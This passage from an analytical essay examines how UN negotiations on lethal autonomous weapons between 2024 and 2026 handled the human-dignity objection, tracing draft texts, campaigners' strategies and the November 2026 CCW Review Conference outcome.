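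In July 2024, the Secretary-General published the views he had collected in report A/79/88. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student debaters, reproduces part of it. The report combines the governments' submissions in a single summary, "without prejudice to their individual positions", and covers concerns and potential benefits. Because the summary is combined, it can't show how much weight each government gives to dignity, or whether a government that mentions dignity would still object to an AWS that was safer for civilians.

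UN Secretary-General António Guterres has used stronger moral language than most governments. In October 2023, he and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly asked states to agree on binding prohibitions and restrictions by 2026, and called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that people must not cross. They renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing that line. Larson (2026), in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, reports that Guterres had called killing by machines without human control "morally repugnant" the month before.

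Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, gave reporters a legal reason for the renewed appeal, although a moral line sounds like an objection in principle. He said that anti-personnel AWS and unpredictable AWS were "the most unacceptable" and carried the biggest risks of breaking IHL. The ICRC gave the same legal reason in its working paper that month.

The appeals also asked for more than the GGE had authority to deliver. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, In den Bosch told the New York consultations that a legally binding instrument went beyond the group's mandate. The mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" and leave open whether it would be binding.

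### What the drafts contained and what they lost

In den Bosch worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. UNODA (2026) lists two versions circulated for the 2026 sessions, then a draft report in July, a revised draft on 3 September and the final report. The wording closest to the dignity objection changed as follows:

| Version | Relevant wording |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | A ban on using AWS that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement" |
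| May 2025 | Use restricted to military objectives by nature |
| December 2025 | The Martens clause; "due regard for ethical considerations"; use restricted to "military objects" |
| July 2026 | A human must be able to assess ethical considerations; the restriction on targets is gone |
| September 2026, final report | No ethical considerations, according to Panama |

Of these versions, the November 2024 ban described in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* came closest to the deliberation argument. By December 2025 it had become a statement that human judgement and control are "needed" to comply with the law. Human Rights Watch complained in January 2026 that this didn't make clear that weapons lacking such control should be illegal. The change also tied control to legal compliance. If human control is needed only to comply with IHL, it would not be needed for a machine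 that complied without it.

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) does not mention dignity or ban AWS that target people. It does prohibit both attacks on civilians and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but existing law already forbids these. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reports that observers at an online meeting in January asked for a ban on AWS that target people. At the time, In den Bosch was urging delegations not to raise new ideas. In August, Stop Killer Robots said the ban was among the issues not under discussion at the GGE.

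Yet the December text came close to such a ban without stating one. It advised states to restrict the use of AWS "to military objects". Read literally, this would rule out using them against soldiers, because a soldier is not an object. The ICRC treats the passage as a restriction to military objectives by nature, which would have much the same effect. But the measure's stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians and civilian objects, so it was not meant to protect the enemy soldier's dignity, even if he would have benefited. It was also only one of several measures that states "should" take. By July it was gone, and the ICRC asked for its return.

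The ethical wording was weak even before it was removed. In January 2026, In den Bosch described one of his changes as "detangling" legal and ethical obligations. In the December version, a human had to assess the legal obligations, while states had to ensure "due regard" for ethical considerations. A commander could meet that standard by thinking about the dignity of the people in the area and then launching the weapon anyway, so it seems the wording would hardly have constrained an army.

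The record doesn't show who had the ethical wording removed. On 3 September, In den Bosch sent the paragraphs on the human role to an informal evening session. Austria said the following week that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the gaps that resulted. Whoever objected to the ethical wording may have wanted the text to restate existing law, and so opposed anything that might suggest a further duty, without objecting to ethics as such.

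Delegations also disagreed about the Martens clause. Finland, France and Mexico wanted to drop or shorten its opening words, which limit it to cases that treaties don't cover. Without those words, the principles of humanity and public conscience would also have applied in cases that treaties do cover, which might have given the dignity objection a slightly firmer legal basis. The December version kept the opening words.

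In the final negotiations, the GGE had to decide which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapon systems, a question that bears implicitly on dignity. On 4 September, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding of an exception for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". The phrase means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. It doesn't cover a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack.

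So an officer who watches a trench all morning and sends drones against the soldiers in it may not be using a lethal autonomous weapon system in the GGE's sense, while a commander who gives the drones an area and a target profile would be. The argument from personal relations supports a similar distinction. In den Bosch didn't give a moral reason for the exception, and he may have needed it to get agreement from armies that already use such weapons. But the exception shows that negotiators can write a rule about how closely a human decision is connected to its targets without first agreeing on what dignity means.

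### The advice to put dignity first

Rosert and Sauer warned in 2019 that campaigners against autonomous weapons were relying on the wrong argument. They had copied the successful campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, which presented those weapons as indiscriminate. Rosert and Sauer saw three risks in this approach. Better technology might enable autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants well enough. Stressing the danger to civilians also suggests that using the weapons to kill combatants is acceptable. And governments could respond by only restricting the weapons, such as by allowing them only at sea or in areas without civilians. Rosert and Sauer therefore want campaigners to argue primarily that letting an algorithm decide to kill anyone violates human dignity.

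Defenders of the dignity objection answer the complaint that dignity is vague by noting that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are also vague, yet workable in IHL. This reply is only partly convincing. People who disagree about hard cases of proportionality usually agree about easy ones, but they disagree about dignity even in the central case, which is whether an AWS wrongs a lawful target whom a pilot could have killed in the same way.

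Much of what Rosert and Sauer predicted has happened. Russia still argues that the weapons will reduce harm, and the GGE's drafts consisted mostly of restrictions meant to secure compliance with IHL. Stop Killer Robots raised a similar worry in August 2026, warning that as the talks focused increasingly on compliance with international law, governments risked downplaying the wider importance of human control.

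Campaigners have followed the advice only in part. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (April 2025) argues that AWS would threaten human dignity, but also the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, and the principle of non-discrimination. At the GGE in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots defended a ban on anti-personnel AWS with an argument about bias. Its *Box IV* (2026) says that engineers can reduce algorithmic bias but not eliminate it, so biased weapons would kill people from groups that already suffer discrimination. This objection is serious, but it depends on how well the weapons work, and it would favour the machines if soldiers turned out to be more biased.

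Putting dignity first probably would not have changed the result in the CCW. Human Rights Watch cited dignity in January 2026, and the final report still contains no ban. The governments that opposed binding rules would presumably have opposed them whatever reason campaigners gave. Rosert and Sauer concede that dignity is not a crucial point of reference in the CCW. They had in mind other UN bodies or a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, like those on landmines and cluster munitions. Their advice has not been properly tested in a negotiation without a veto.

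They also expect dignity to appeal to the public, because people react viscerally to AWS, and to withstand arguments about consequences better than legal claims do. The first expectation is reasonable, but the second is weaker, given how many Americans in the Nigeria experiment switched to the autonomous drone once it was slightly safer for civilians. Even if the dignity objection can be defended philosophically in such cases, a campaign needs the public to accept it.

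An argument can be effective without being true, so if the dignity objection can't distinguish the AWS strike from the pilot's in the matched case, campaigners shouldn't lead with it merely because engineers find it hard to refute.

### The November 2026 conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow the GGE's report. Many states supported a treaty, though counts differ because they measure different things. By August, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that supported a binding instrument, including some outside the CCW. More than 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Jurist reported that, halfway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group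 that wanted a binding protocol.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. In the final hours, countries that wanted a treaty softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing.

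In a deal announced on 21 November, the parties gave the GGE a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems under IHL. The group must report back in 2028. The decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument, and the parties won't decide whether the result should be binding until the group has drafted it.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward. That is partly fair, since the mandate is now for an instrument itself rather than only elements of one. But it falls well short of what the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots wanted. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty at once, and Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay a ban on anti-personnel AWS.

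Governments reportedly argued about whether the rules should be binding and whether existing IHL is enough, rather than about dignity. But the dispute still bears on dignity, because existing IHL has no rule that a human must be the one to select an enemy soldier as a target. A government that says IHL is enough implies that the law needs no extra protection for that soldier, whether or not it has considered his dignity. It could defend this view by arguing that machine selection doesn't wrong him, or that the wrong is too small to justify a treaty. In Geneva, it could also withhold its consent without making either argument.

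The new mandate leaves room for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapon systems that target people. An instrument under international humanitarian law can forbid things that the law now allows, as the protocol on blinding lasers did. The ban could go into the draft in 2027 or 2028, but it would need the agreement of the governments that refused to negotiate a treaty in 2026.
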